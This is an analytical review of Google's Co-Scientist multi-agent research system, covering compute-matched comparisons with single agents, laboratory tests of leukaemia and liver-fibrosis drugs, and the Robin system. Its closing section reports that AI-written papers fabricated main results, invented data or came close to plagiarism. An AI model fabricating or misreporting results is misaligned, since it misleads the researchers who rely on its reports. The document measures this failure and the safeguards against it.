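In the audit, multi-agent systems beat a single model's single answer in 123 comparisons that also included a result against several sampled answers. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared when the single model could sample several answers. When the single model could sample several answers or had a matching budget, the multi-agent systems were 4.2 percentage points less accurate on average.

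Working out a matching budget takes some care, because agents in a debate read one another's messages as well as writing their own. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the number of single answers that use as many tokens as one debate:

k = KT + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

K is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds, and r is the answer's share of the tokens when a model reads the prompt and answers once. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, the result is 10 + 10 = 20, so comparing that debate with five single answers would give the debate four times the budget.

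### When several agents help

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect little from dividing the work. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that agents write from C for one another. The messages can't contain more information about the answer than the material they came from:

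I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much you can learn about one thing from another. A summary can lose clues from its source but can't add new ones, so an ideal single reader of C would do at least as well as an ideal reader of M.

Tran and Kiela then compared one agent with five multi-agent designs on questions that require several linked facts. They gave each design the same limit on thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. The first two columns below show averages over four models and two sets of questions. The last column is for Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, the harder set.

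| Design | All models, 1,000 tokens | All models, 10,000 tokens | Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 41.8% | 42.6% | 42.8% |
| One agent, prompted to analyse the question first | 39.7% | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| Planner and workers in sequence | 37.9% | 38.7% | 39.2% |
| Workers on parallel subtasks | 36.9% | 39.9% | 41.0% |
| Workers with different roles | 38.1% | 42.3% | 44.7% |
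| Debate | 38.8% | 42.0% | 45.8% |
| Several answers and a judge | 33.3% | 42.0% | 44.5% |

The single agent has the best average at both budgets, but at 10,000 tokens most of the differences are tiny. Debate did better than the single agent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is relevant because Co-Scientist also uses Gemini models and debates. However, the budgets were upper limits, and a Gemini model often stops thinking long before it reaches the limit. In an analysis of Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1,000 tokens, the planner and its workers wrote about twice as much visible reasoning as the single agent. Some of debate's lead on Gemini may therefore come from extra computation.

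The theory also assumes the single agent makes perfect use of everything it reads, but real models don't. Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging the context given to Qwen3-30B, a smaller model. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent was still ahead, but at 70% the planner and its workers were clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences on a similar topic narrowed the single agent's lead without reversing it.

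This exception may be the best argument for Co-Scientist's design. A long run produces hundreds of hypotheses, reviews and debates, with many repetitions and some errors. One agent that had to consider all of this at once might lose track of what mattered, while a tournament judge reads only two hypotheses and their reviews. The experiment supports this argument only loosely, because random tokens are a much cruder problem than a large number of mediocre reviews.

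The failures in these tests also suggest that breadth can be useful. Tran and Kiela found that, on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the planner and its workers considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent. Sometimes this led them to an answer the single agent had missed, but more often they drifted from the question. Drifting is a problem when there is one right answer, but a scientist looking for unexpected hypotheses might welcome some of it.

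Kim and colleagues also found that when the base model was strong enough for a single agent to solve more than about 45% of the tasks, adding agents tended to make results worse. The largest gain from adding agents was on financial analysis, where a single agent succeeded only 34.9% of the time. On web research, the benchmark closest to a literature search, central coordination made almost no difference, but agents that communicated directly with each other did 9.2% better than a single agent.

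Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of steps rather than the tokens used, so the budgets were only roughly equal. The 45% figure is hard to apply to open research questions because nobody knows what share of them Gemini can answer. Still, it suggests that a division of labour that helped Gemini 2.0 could become unnecessary, or even harmful, with a stronger model. In Tran and Kiela's tests of successive Gemini versions, better models raised the scores of both designs, and the single agent usually stayed slightly ahead.

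### Equal computation on open-ended research

All of those benchmarks have known answers, so they can't establish what happens when agents generate hypotheses. *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest equal-budget experiment on open-ended science. In its system, ASCollab, 16 GPT-4o agents searched genetic and clinical data from three cancers for new findings.

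In each of 40 rounds, every agent could analyse data, search the literature, invite others to collaborate and write up a finding. Other agents reviewed the reports, and the best half went into a shared archive. For comparison, the researchers ran the agents with the same settings and computing budget but without the archive or the directory of other agents, so each could build only on its own work.

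A cancer expert then rated the top 25 findings from each version. The connected agents' findings scored higher for novelty and quality, and none of the 25 duplicated another. Almost half of the isolated agents' findings overlapped substantially, and the researchers had to filter out repeats to get 25 different ones.

This is good evidence that shared memory can keep agents from repeating one another. It is weaker evidence about specialised roles, because both versions had 16 agents. A single agent with a list of its earlier ideas might avoid repetition just as well. The quality ratings also come from one expert, who read 50 findings, none of which the team tested in a laboratory.

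Other studies of research ideas report gains for groups of agents, but they make it hard to tell whether the gains come from collaboration or from extra computation. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites VirSci, a simulated community of scientists, which scored 5.24 for novelty against 4.94 for a single-agent version of another system, AI Scientist. The two systems were built separately, so the difference could as easily come from their prompts or tools as from the number of agents. *Beyond Brainstorming* (2025) found that groups did better on strategic vision, integration of ideas and methodological rigour than one agent that repeatedly criticised its own proposal. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) tested a multi-agent system and three competing methods on 100 topics with the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but did not control for how much computation each method used to generate ideas.

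None of these experiments compares Co-Scientist's particular division of labour with a single agent on the same budget. Google could run that test with what it already has. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends a simple opponent for open-ended tasks, where agents can't vote on an answer: draw many independent responses, then have the model read them all once and choose or combine the best. For Co-Scientist, the comparison might have three arms, all with the same Gemini model, the same search tools and the same total number of tokens:

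- One agent works through the goal in a single long session, keeping notes on its ideas and their weaknesses.
- The model writes many hypotheses independently, and a final call selects the best five.
- Co-Scientist runs as usual and returns its top five.

Experts who had not written the goals could then compare the three lists blind. If Co-Scientist beat the single agent but only tied with the independent hypotheses, its advantage would probably come from producing many candidates and choosing among them. If it beat both, more of its advantage would come from the reviews, debates and rewriting.

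The test would need many more goals than the developers' expert comparison had. With one verdict per goal, it would need about 47 goals to have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 70% for one list over another. Detecting a 60% preference would take nearly 200. With only 11 goals, one list would have to win at least 10 for the result to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

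## What the laboratory studies tested and who chose what

An experiment can test a hypothesis, while expert ratings and tournament scores are opinions about it. Gottweis and colleagues report laboratory evidence in three areas: drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), drugs for liver scarring, and the spread of certain pieces of DNA between bacteria. In each area, people's choices also shaped the result.

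| Study | What the system supplied | What people chose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AML, earlier evidence allowed | 30 top-ranked drugs | Five drugs to test | Three inhibited leukaemia cells |
| AML, no earlier evidence allowed | A ranked list of drugs | Three drugs to test | One, KIRA6, inhibited leukaemia cells |
| AML, combinations | Seven sets of two or three drugs | The cells to test them on | Five sets worked better than expected in one cell line, three in another |
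| Liver scarring | Ranked hypotheses about drug targets | Three targets | Drugs against two of them reduced scarring |
| Bacterial DNA | Ranked explanations | A question whose answer the team already knew | The top explanation matched |

### Leukaemia drugs with earlier evidence

The developers gave Co-Scientist a list of 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, giving 78,200 possible drug-cancer pairs. Oncologists reviewed 78 of the resulting proposals favourably, and the team then tested the acute myeloid leukaemia (AML) candidates in the laboratory. In this first search, the system could propose drugs that already had some evidence against the disease.

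Oncologists reviewed the 30 top-ranked drug candidates and picked five. They favoured drugs that act on several processes at once, especially inflammation, metabolism and cell growth, because these are involved in relapse and resistance to treatment. They also looked for existing laboratory evidence that a drug's mechanism mattered in AML.

The laboratory grew leukaemia cells in dishes, added each drug at a range of doses and measured how much growth fell. The usual summary of such a test is the IC50, the concentration that produces half the maximum inhibition, so a lower IC50 means a more potent drug. Concentrations here are in nanomolar (nM), or billionths of a mole per litre.

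Binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin inhibited the leukaemia cells, while pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate did not. Binimetinib, a melanoma drug, had the strongest result. Its IC50 was as low as 2 nM in three of the four leukaemia lines and much higher in TK6, a control line of non-leukaemic white blood cells.

Three out of five is a good result, but with so few drugs the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The two statins also show how much a cell test depends on details that a hypothesis may leave out. Cerivastatin and pravastatin block the same enzyme, so an argument based on that enzyme would apply equally to both. But pravastatin dissolves in water and has trouble entering most cells outside the liver, which may be why only cerivastatin worked. Although cerivastatin worked in the cell test, its manufacturer had withdrawn it in 2001 after some patients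 died of muscle damage.

Binimetinib had also been tested in AML before. A phase II trial, a mid-sized test in patients, found that the drug by itself did little for people with relapsed disease and mutations in the RAS genes who had already had many treatments. Co-Scientist proposed giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead, without first testing their tumours for mutations. The cell experiments can't show whether that would work, because they compare cell lines, not patients at different stages of treatment.

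The developers later asked the system for a fuller clinical analysis, covering patients' age and health, genetic risk, side effects and how the body processes the drug. It recommended binimetinib for frail patients who had already had many treatments. Its stated reason was that the body breaks binimetinib down by a route that avoids a common interaction with antifungal medicines, which AML patients often need. The point about antifungals is useful, but these patients closely resemble those in the disappointing trial, whereas the first proposal was for newly diagnosed patients. Gottweis and colleagues call the analysis successful and do not comment on the conflict.

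### KIRA6 and its prediction

For the second search, the developers asked for drugs that nobody had repurposed for AML and that had no laboratory evidence of working against it. They withheld expert feedback and DepMap scores, which measure how much cancer cells depend on particular genes. They describe this as a test of what the system can propose "without oversight", though experts again reviewed the list and chose three drugs to test.

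Two of the three, nanvuranlat and leflunomide, had little effect on MOLM-13, one of the leukaemia lines. The third, KIRA6, blocks a protein called IRE1α, which cells use to cope with a build-up of misfolded proteins. The hypothesis was that leukaemia cells depend on IRE1α more than healthy cells do.

The system's hypothesis also predicted that KIRA6 would work best in cells with FLT3-ITD, a common AML mutation that makes a growth signal overactive. MOLM-13 cells carry this mutation, and an example of the leukaemia goal specifies a drug that inhibits AML lines, "particularly MOLM13".

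The results can be turned into a rough estimate of what one dose would do to each line. In the simplest dose-response curve, the inhibition depends only on the dose and the IC50:

share of growth inhibited = dose ÷ (dose + IC50)

The last column applies this formula to a dose of 100 nM.

| Cell line | IC50 of KIRA6 | Compared with the control | Estimated inhibition at 100 nM |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 nM | 18 times more sensitive | 91% |
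| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 nM | 1.25 times more sensitive | 41% |
| TK6 (control) | 180 nM | – | 36% |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 nM | 4.8 times less sensitive | 10% |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 nM | 9.7 times less sensitive | 5% |

The prediction about FLT3-ITD failed. MOLM-13, which has the mutation, was the least sensitive of the five cell lines, and KG-1a, which lacks it, was 175 times more sensitive. On this evidence, a scientist who followed the written reasoning and chose trial patients with FLT3-ITD would have chosen the wrong ones.

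Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold gap between KG-1a and the control, which they call a potential therapeutic window, meaning a range of doses that harms the cancer but spares healthy cells. That is a reasonable interpretation for KG-1a, but HL-60 and MOLM-13 have no such window, because any dose strong enough to stop these leukaemia cells would stop the control cells first. The control is also a single line descended from B cells, whereas a patient's bone marrow contains the stem cells that produce all blood cells. Testing KIRA6 on healthy marrow cells would provide better evidence about its safety.

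The developers suggest that KIRA6 works best on primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells such as KG-1a. They may be right, which would matter because such cells often survive chemotherapy. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the data, and it rests mainly on one cell line. A proper check would be to test several other primitive lines, with the expected order of sensitivity written down beforehand.

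The choice of cell lines affects how well each drug appears to work. KIRA6 might well have looked like a failure if the laboratory had tested it only on MOLM-13. Gottweis and colleagues report that nanvuranlat and leflunomide did little to MOLM-13, which leaves open whether either would have worked on KG-1a. The developers chose the cell lines partly on the system's advice and partly on a clinical expert's.

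### Whether KIRA6 works for the stated reason

KIRA6 may inhibit leukaemia cells in a different way from the one hypothesised. *The unfolded protein response modulators GSK2606414 and KIRA6 are potent KIT inhibitors* reported in 2019 that KIRA6 also blocks KIT, a receptor that helps blood cells grow, even in cells from which the researchers had removed IRE1. *Stress-induced inflammation evoked by immunogenic cell death is blunted* reported that KIRA6 stopped skin cancer cells from releasing an inflammatory signal, even when the cells had no IRE1α. The researchers traced that effect to another protein, HSP60.

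*IRE1α Inhibitors as a Promising Therapeutic Strategy in Blood Malignancies* notes that two other IRE1α inhibitors, including the related compound KIRA8, had failed to reduce cell survival in a screen of more than 300 tumour cell lines. If blocking IRE1α rarely kills cancer cells in a dish, KIRA6's IC50 of 10 nM in KG-1a needs an explanation. KG-1a may depend on IRE1α to an unusual degree, or KIRA6 may be acting on something else.

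The laboratory could separate these possibilities by deleting IRE1α from KG-1a cells and adding KIRA6 again. If the drug still inhibited the cells at 10 nM, the proposed mechanism would be wrong. An easier check would be to try other IRE1α blockers on the same cells. *Infliction of proteotoxic stresses by impairment of the unfolded protein response* did this in 2017 with mast cell leukaemia, a rare blood cancer, and found that three blockers, including KIRA6, slowed the growth of the same cell line. This is better evidence that IRE1α is the target than a result from one drug alone.

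Even in that experiment, cell death kept rising at KIRA6 doses of 3,000 and 10,000 nM, although 1,000 nM was already enough to shut down IRE1α's main task in the cell. The researchers suggested that KIRA6 might be so toxic because it blocks two of IRE1α's activities at once. Effects on other proteins could also explain its toxicity.

The 2017 result also bears on novelty, because it showed that KIRA6 killed cells of a different leukaemia years before Co-Scientist proposed the drug for AML. The system's own review rated the hypothesis as moderately novel and noted that researchers had already explored IRE1α as a target in AML, though not with KIRA6. The caption to the results in the *Nature* paper, however, calls KIRA6 "completely novel".

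"Repurposing" is also a doubtful term for the KIRA6 result, which is better described as a possible new use for a research chemical. Gottweis and colleagues define repurposing as finding new uses for approved drugs, which they say "have established safety profiles and are readily available". KIRA6 is a laboratory compound that has not been through clinical trials, so it has neither advantage. Nobody knows what concentration a patient could tolerate, so it is impossible to say whether 10 nM is a realistic dose. Before KIRA6 could become a treatment, it would need the same years of safety testing as any new drug.

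### Drug combinations

Two drugs are synergistic if their combined effect is greater than expected from their separate effects. Finding such combinations by trial and error is expensive because a list of 2,300 drugs allows about 2.6 million pairs and 2 billion sets of three. The developers therefore had Co-Scientist propose combinations for AML and tested seven of them on MOLM-13 and KG-1a cells.

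| | Synergistic in KG-1a | Not synergistic in KG-1a |
|---|---|---|
| Synergistic in MOLM-13 | 2 | 3 |
| Not synergistic in MOLM-13 | 1 | 1 |

Six of the seven combinations were synergistic in at least one cell line, but only two were synergistic in both. Five were synergistic in one line and three in the other, so if the results in the two lines were unrelated, the expected overlap would be about 2.1 (5 × 3 ÷ 7). These results give no sign that synergy in one kind of leukaemia cell carries over to another, though seven combinations are too few to be sure. Gottweis and colleagues think the cells' different mutations explain the pattern, and say further work is needed to establish which patients might respond.

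Whether a result counts as synergy depends on what one expects the drugs to do together. For pairs, the developers used the Chou–Talalay combination index:

CI = a ÷ A + b ÷ B

a and b are the doses of the two drugs that together produce a given effect, and A and B are the doses that would produce it alone. Suppose the effect takes 100 nM of one drug alone or 200 nM of the other alone, but only 30 nM and 60 nM when the cells receive both. The index is then 30/100 + 60/200 = 0.6, and any value below 1 is synergy.

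For sets of three drugs, they used two other standards. The highest single agent model expects a combination to do only as well as its best member. The Bliss model assumes that the drugs act independently, so each one acts on whatever growth the others have left:

expected inhibition = 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b) × (1 − c)

In this formula, a, b and c are the shares of growth that each drug inhibits on its own. If those shares are 40%, 30% and 20%, the expected combined inhibition is about 66% under the Bliss model and 40% under the highest single agent model. A measured result of 60% would count as slight antagonism under the Bliss model but as synergy under the highest single agent model. The Bliss model is the stricter test here, and a combination that passes only the highest single agent test may show little more than that three drugs work better than one.

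The charts for sets of three drugs make the interactions look stronger than they typically are. A flat chart can show the doses of only two drugs, so each square shows the strongest positive interaction across all doses of the third. Choosing the strongest value favors measurements that are high by chance. If the third drug had five doses, no real interaction existed, and measurement error was typically 5 percentage points, the average square would still show an apparent synergy of almost 6 points. Showing only the strongest value can also hide doses at which the drugs interfere with one another. A separate chart for each dose of the third drug would avoid these problems.

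The text describes tests of the combinations on the two leukaemia lines but not on TK6. That matters more for combinations than for single drugs, because drugs that reinforce each other against cancer cells may also do so against healthy ones. Some of the ingredients are also far from clinical use. JQ1, part of one set of three, is a research compound like KIRA6, although olaparib, in the same set as JQ1, is an established cancer drug.

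### Liver fibrosis

Fibrosis is the build-up of scar tissue, and severe liver fibrosis has few treatments. Gary Peltz's laboratory at Stanford tests possible drugs on organoids, tiny clusters of human liver cells grown in a dish. The researchers add TGF-beta, a signalling molecule that promotes scarring, and see whether a drug prevents the scarring without poisoning the cells.

Researchers asked Co-Scientist for epigenetic causes of fibrosis, the scarring of tissue. Epigenetic changes alter which genes a cell uses without changing the DNA sequence, often by changing how tightly the DNA is packed. Experts selected three top-ranked hypotheses, each about a different protein that makes such changes, and Co-Scientist identified drugs that target these proteins. Drugs against two of the three proteins reduced scarring. PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* identifies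 the successful classes as HDAC inhibitors and BRD4 inhibitors. HDACs are enzymes that help to pack DNA tightly, and BRD4 helps to switch genes on.

The preprint of *AI-assisted Drug Re-purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Inchai and colleagues, 2025) gives results for 14 drugs, and the journal version covers 25. Three drugs already known to reduce fibrosis also worked in the organoids, which shows that the test can detect a useful drug.

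The best-known result is for vorinostat, an HDAC inhibitor that US regulators have approved for cancer. It reduced TGF-beta-induced changes in DNA packing by 91%. This figure does not measure scarring, and because vorinostat acts directly on DNA packing, a large effect there is expected whether or not the drug helps the liver. The stronger evidence is that vorinostat reduced fibrosis in the organoids and that healthy liver cells regrew.

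The liver study includes a comparison that the leukaemia experiments lack. According to Google DeepMind, Peltz also chose two drugs himself, because they featured prominently in research on liver fibrosis, and neither helped. Two of the system's three drugs succeeded. The difference could be due to chance, because even if the drugs' success had nothing to do with who proposed them, both successes would fall among the system's three 30% of the time. The comparison is also with only one person using one rule, and a panel of liver specialists might have chosen better.

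Google DeepMind's account and the *Nature* paper also differ on who made the selection. Google DeepMind says Co-Scientist selected three candidates, while Gottweis and colleagues write that experts selected the three hypotheses. Both could be true if the experts simply accepted Co-Scientist's top three, but then their selection added little. If they passed over some higher-ranked ideas, they deserve part of the credit for the success.

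Critics questioned how new the drugs were. *Google AI* (2025), a blog post, reports the writer David Gerard's objection that people had already studied them for liver fibrosis. Google DeepMind partly concedes this, saying that one of the two successful drugs had appeared in only "a handful of papers" on the subject and comparing finding it to finding a needle in a haystack. Peltz told PsyPost that the output surprised him even though he was writing a grant application in the same area.

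The objection and the reply are mostly compatible. Picking a neglected drug out of a huge literature is useful, and a scientist with little time might never have found those papers. But it is a different achievement from thinking of a treatment nobody had considered, and Gottweis and colleagues blur the two by calling the targets "novel".

### The bacterial question

José Penadés asked Co-Scientist how cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that can carry antibiotic resistance genes from one bacterium to another, had spread among so many species. They travel using parts borrowed from phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a shell that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium. Each kind of tail fits only a narrow range of bacteria, so the wide spread of cf-PICIs was puzzling.

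The unpublished answer from Penadés's team was that cf-PICIs build their own shells and attach them to tails from many different phages. After two days, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs use diverse phage tails. "We were shocked," Penadés said in New Scientist's *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?*. He emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer.

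The same article reports that the system had also received a paper the team published in 2023, on how cf-PICIs steal phage tails. The step from that paper to the answer is fairly short:

1. A phage's tail determines which bacteria it can enter.
2. cf-PICIs make their own shells and take their tails from phages, as the 2023 paper showed.
3. cf-PICIs appear in many species of bacteria.
4. They therefore probably take tails from many kinds of phage.

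Only the last line was unpublished. According to *Google AI*, Gerard objects that the 2023 paper already contained a version of the hypothesis and that the BBC's coverage left this out. Penadés partly agrees. He told New Scientist that everything had already been published, "but in different bits", and that the system had put them together.

The last step was less obvious to the scientists than it may seem, because in 2023 they believed that cf-PICIs could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that the shells can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. New Scientist suggests that the system may have reached the answer because it overlooked this supposed limit. If so, overlooking a mistaken assumption helped in this case, but a system that overlooks limits will also propose ideas that real limits rule out.

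Comparing the system's two days with the team's many years can mislead. Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* says that the team had been pondering the topic for over ten years. The team said that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved years of work. But the 2023 paper did not exist then, so the system would have lacked the most important clue. The team's years in the laboratory also established that the explanation was true, while the system only proposed it.

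The people who wrote the question already knew the answer, which could have influenced what they asked and which papers they supplied. Gottweis and colleagues say the system received only minimal background information, but even context chosen in good faith can point toward the right area. A scientist who doesn't know the answer couldn't provide that guidance. A stricter test would have someone outside the team write the question from the published literature alone.

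Penadés and his colleagues write in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that some of the system's top five hypotheses opened new lines of research. These hypotheses may prove more informative than the match, because nobody knew in advance whether they were right.

### "All hypotheses" verified

The caption to the first figure in the *Nature* paper ends with the claim that "All hypotheses generated by Co-Scientist were subsequently verified" in independent laboratory experiments. The paper's own results contradict this if "verified" means "confirmed":

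| Tested alone | Worked | Had little or no effect |
|---|---|---|
| AML drugs, earlier evidence allowed | Binimetinib, pacritinib, cerivastatin | Pravastatin, dimethyl fumarate |
| AML drugs, no earlier evidence allowed | KIRA6 | Nanvuranlat, leflunomide |
| Liver targets | Two | One |

Six of the 11 candidates worked. The preprint's version of the figure lists leflunomide beside KIRA6 as an example of completely novel repurposing, although leflunomide had little effect in the laboratory.

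The caption's word "verified" is inaccurate even if it only means "tested". Experts left out 25 of the 30 drugs in the first leukaemia search, and nobody reports testing them. In the bacteria study, the experiments came before the hypothesis. "Independent" is also too strong, since the people who led the liver and bacteria experiments are co-authors of the *Nature* paper. The paper's closing discussion is more careful and calls the validation preliminary.

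### What the results say about the agents

The experiments show that Co-Scientist can supply ideas that experts consider worth testing and that tests in cells sometimes support. They provide much less evidence about whether its tournament, reviews and rewriting produced those ideas, because the published results cover only ideas that an expert had chosen.

In the first leukaemia search, oncologists chose five of the 30 top-ranked drugs for testing, and three inhibited the cells. If 18 of the 30 would have inhibited them, five picked at random would include three successes on average, and the oncologists' judgement would have added nothing. If only six would have, a random choice would produce three or more successes about 4% of the time, but oncologists who were good at choosing AML drugs could still have found three. The published result is consistent with either case, or anything between.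 Testing five randomly chosen drugs from the 25 that the oncologists rejected would have helped to distinguish these cases, and would have cost about as much as the original experiment.

The experiments also did not test the ranking. Every candidate came from near the top, so the results don't show whether drugs near the bottom would have done worse. The tournament is central to the design, and a laboratory could check it directly by testing some low-ranked hypotheses.

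The leukaemia and liver experiments also did not include candidates from another AI system. Binimetinib had already been through a trial in AML patients, so Gemini might well have suggested it in answer to a single question. The bacterial puzzle is easier to test on other models because the comparison needs no laboratory, and Penadés and his colleagues did some benchmarking. A fair comparison gets harder over time because newer models may have been trained on the published answer.

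A full comparison would be most practical with the leukaemia assay. A laboratory could test drugs from Co-Scientist's top ranks, drugs from its lower ranks, drugs that Gemini proposed alone with the same computation and search tools, and drugs drawn at random from the approved list. The random group matters because many cancer drugs inhibit leukaemia cells in a dish, so some drugs on any list will succeed. The staff running the tests should not know where each drug came from, and no expert should remove candidates beforehand. Each group would need about 42 drugs to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 30%. That is far more than the eight single drugs in the *Nature* paper, but few for a laboratory that routinely screens hundreds of compounds on cell lines.

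## How other systems add experiments and data analysis

Co-Scientist's part in the *Nature* study ended with a ranked list and a research overview. People then ran the experiments and interpreted the results. When KIRA6 did not work as predicted, for example, the developers came up with a new explanation themselves.

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of AI systems that act on the physical world, treats proposing an experiment, running it and validating the result as separate responsibilities. Systems differ in which of these they take on:

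| Kind of system | Who runs the experiment | Who analyses the data | What leads to the next hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis generator, such as Co-Scientist in the *Nature* study | People | People | A scientist enters a new goal, review or idea |
| System that also analyses results, such as FutureHouse's Robin | People | Agents | Agents propose a follow-up from the data, and people decide whether to run it |
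| Closed loop | Machines, usually with people supervising | Agents | Results go straight back to the agents |

None of Co-Scientist's seven agents has the job of analysing laboratory data. Nature Asia writes in the press release for the two *Nature* papers that both systems interpret experimental results and refine their hypotheses accordingly, but this description fits only Robin. A scientist can report a failed experiment to Co-Scientist in a review, but only after interpreting the results themselves.

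### Robin

FutureHouse is a San Francisco non-profit that builds AI agents for science. Ghareeb, Chang, Mitchener and colleagues describe its system in *A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery* (2026).

Robin coordinates agents that FutureHouse first built for single tasks. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) lists Crow, Falcon and Owl for searching and summarising the literature, Phoenix for planning chemical syntheses, and Finch for analysing data. Robin mainly uses Crow and Falcon before an experiment and Finch after it.

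The main study looked for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It went roughly like this:

1. Robin searched the literature and proposed a strategy. The retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells at the back of the eye, swallows and digests material that the light-sensing cells shed. Robin suggested looking for drugs that boost this process.
2. It selected candidate drugs, and people tested them on cells.
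3. Robin analysed the measurements and proposed a follow-up experiment to find out how a successful drug worked.
4. People ran the follow-up, which measured the activity of genes in the treated cells. Robin's analysis found that a gene called ABCA1, which makes a pump that moves fats out of cells, had become more active.

The best-known candidate is ripasudil, a glaucoma drug that blocks an enzyme called ROCK. Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* lists a second successful compound, KL001. Ghareeb (2026), in *Robin*, reports that the work included validation in human retinal cells. These results show that a drug changes how cells behave in a dish, but not that it would slow vision loss in people.

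FutureHouse told The Scientist that, to its knowledge, nobody else had proposed ROCK inhibitors for this disease. It also said the discovery was not a "move-37" moment, a reference to a famously unexpected move by AlphaGo. That seems fair, since some people online called the result obvious in retrospect.

Robin runs several independent analyses of the same data and merges them into a consensus. This is useful because an analyst has to make choices, such as how bright a cell must be to count as having swallowed a fluorescent particle. If the conclusion changes from run to run, it probably depends on those choices. But repeated analysis can't correct an error in the experiment, such as swapped labels on two samples, because every run would start from the same mislabeled data.

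Co-Scientist's agents mostly write, review, rank or rewrite hypotheses. Robin's agents correspond more closely to stages of a research project, with some reading papers and another analyzing data. Robin also uses models from two companies, OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, whereas all of Co-Scientist's agents ran on Gemini 2.0.

Co-Scientist therefore puts more effort into improving an idea before anyone tests it, while Robin can learn more from the test. The published studies covered different diseases and used different laboratory methods, so they can't show which approach finds better drugs.

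*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) lists Co-Scientist and Robin in one row of a table, which says that both take a research goal, produce ranked hypotheses and rely on human laboratory experiments to check them. The row is accurate about the physical work but omits Robin's data analysis. Ghareeb and colleagues call their approach "semi-autonomous" in the abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026) reprints.

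Outsiders can inspect more of Robin than of Co-Scientist because FutureHouse has released Robin's code under an open licence. But users who run it need a key to FutureHouse's platform to call Crow and Falcon, according to the instructions reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Robin*.

### Co-Scientist with experiments attached

In August 2026 Google extended Co-Scientist beyond the *Nature* design. The version in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* is still a multi-agent system built on Gemini and still begins by generating hypotheses, but it adds a phase for experiments and another for writing papers.

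Human involvement varied by field. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site summarising a report by The Decoder, people led the materials work, the biology work was collaborative, and the computer science work was autonomous after the initial set-up.

| Task | What Co-Scientist did | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safer route to MXenes | Designed the recipe | Gave 25 rounds of feedback | A layered material whose atomic structure is unconfirmed |
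| Semiconductor films | Adapted recipes and controlled the equipment | Loaded the samples by hand | Three materials grown at the first attempt |
| Patterns in bacterial colonies | Built an image-analysis program and predicted the patterns | Supplied images and unpublished measurements | Three of four shape features matched |
| Medical question-answering | Designed an AI agent | Set up the task and rated the answers | Better benchmark scores, but little difference to physicians |

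The three semiconductors were molybdenum disulfide, molybdenum diselenide and tungsten disulfide, each grown as a layer one molecule thick. Growing all three at the first attempt is impressive because small changes in temperature or gas flow can ruin a film. Preparing a recipe took minutes instead of days. But the crystals were smaller and less even than those from an optimised recipe. Lead author Samuel Schmidgall also said it was unknown whether the recipes would work in other laboratories.

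The bacterial experiment used *E. coli* engineered to spread in different patterns depending on the dose of a chemical called IPTG. Co-Scientist saw images for a few doses and predicted the patterns at others. The predictions filled gaps between known conditions, which is much easier than predicting what a new strain would do. Even so, such predictions could save a laboratory from testing every dose.

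The medical agent, Agent_H, sorts each question by type, writes many candidate answers in parallel and refines them. On two versions of HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, it beat six leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5. As with Co-Scientist, some of the lead may come simply from writing more answers.

Three physicians then compared its answers with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro without knowing which was which. Of nine categories, Agent_H was significantly better in only one, a lower risk of harm. If the researchers used the usual 5% threshold for each category without correcting for the number of tests, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be considerable:

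1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 37%

Reducing harm is a valuable result if it holds up, so it is worth testing on a larger scale. The physicians' ratings also agreed poorly with those of an automatic judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash. An autonomous system can keep improving a score as long as it has computing power, but the score may stop reflecting what doctors care about.

### When the system writes the paper

A system that writes papers can also make up results. The extended Co-Scientist has two defences: a scoring scheme that penalises fabrication and plagiarism, and a module that compares the numbers in a paper with the logs of the code that produced them. Thirty experts wrote 450 reviews of 150 machine-written papers without knowing which system had written each one. TechFeed gives these results:

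| Problem | Co-Scientist with the modules | Co-Scientist without them | Comparison system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated main results | 4% | 46% | 90% |
| Entirely invented data | 0% | – | 44% |
| Content close to plagiarism | 16% | – | 60% |

The drop from 46% to 4% is too large to be due to chance. If each version wrote 50 of the papers, 4% would be two papers, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

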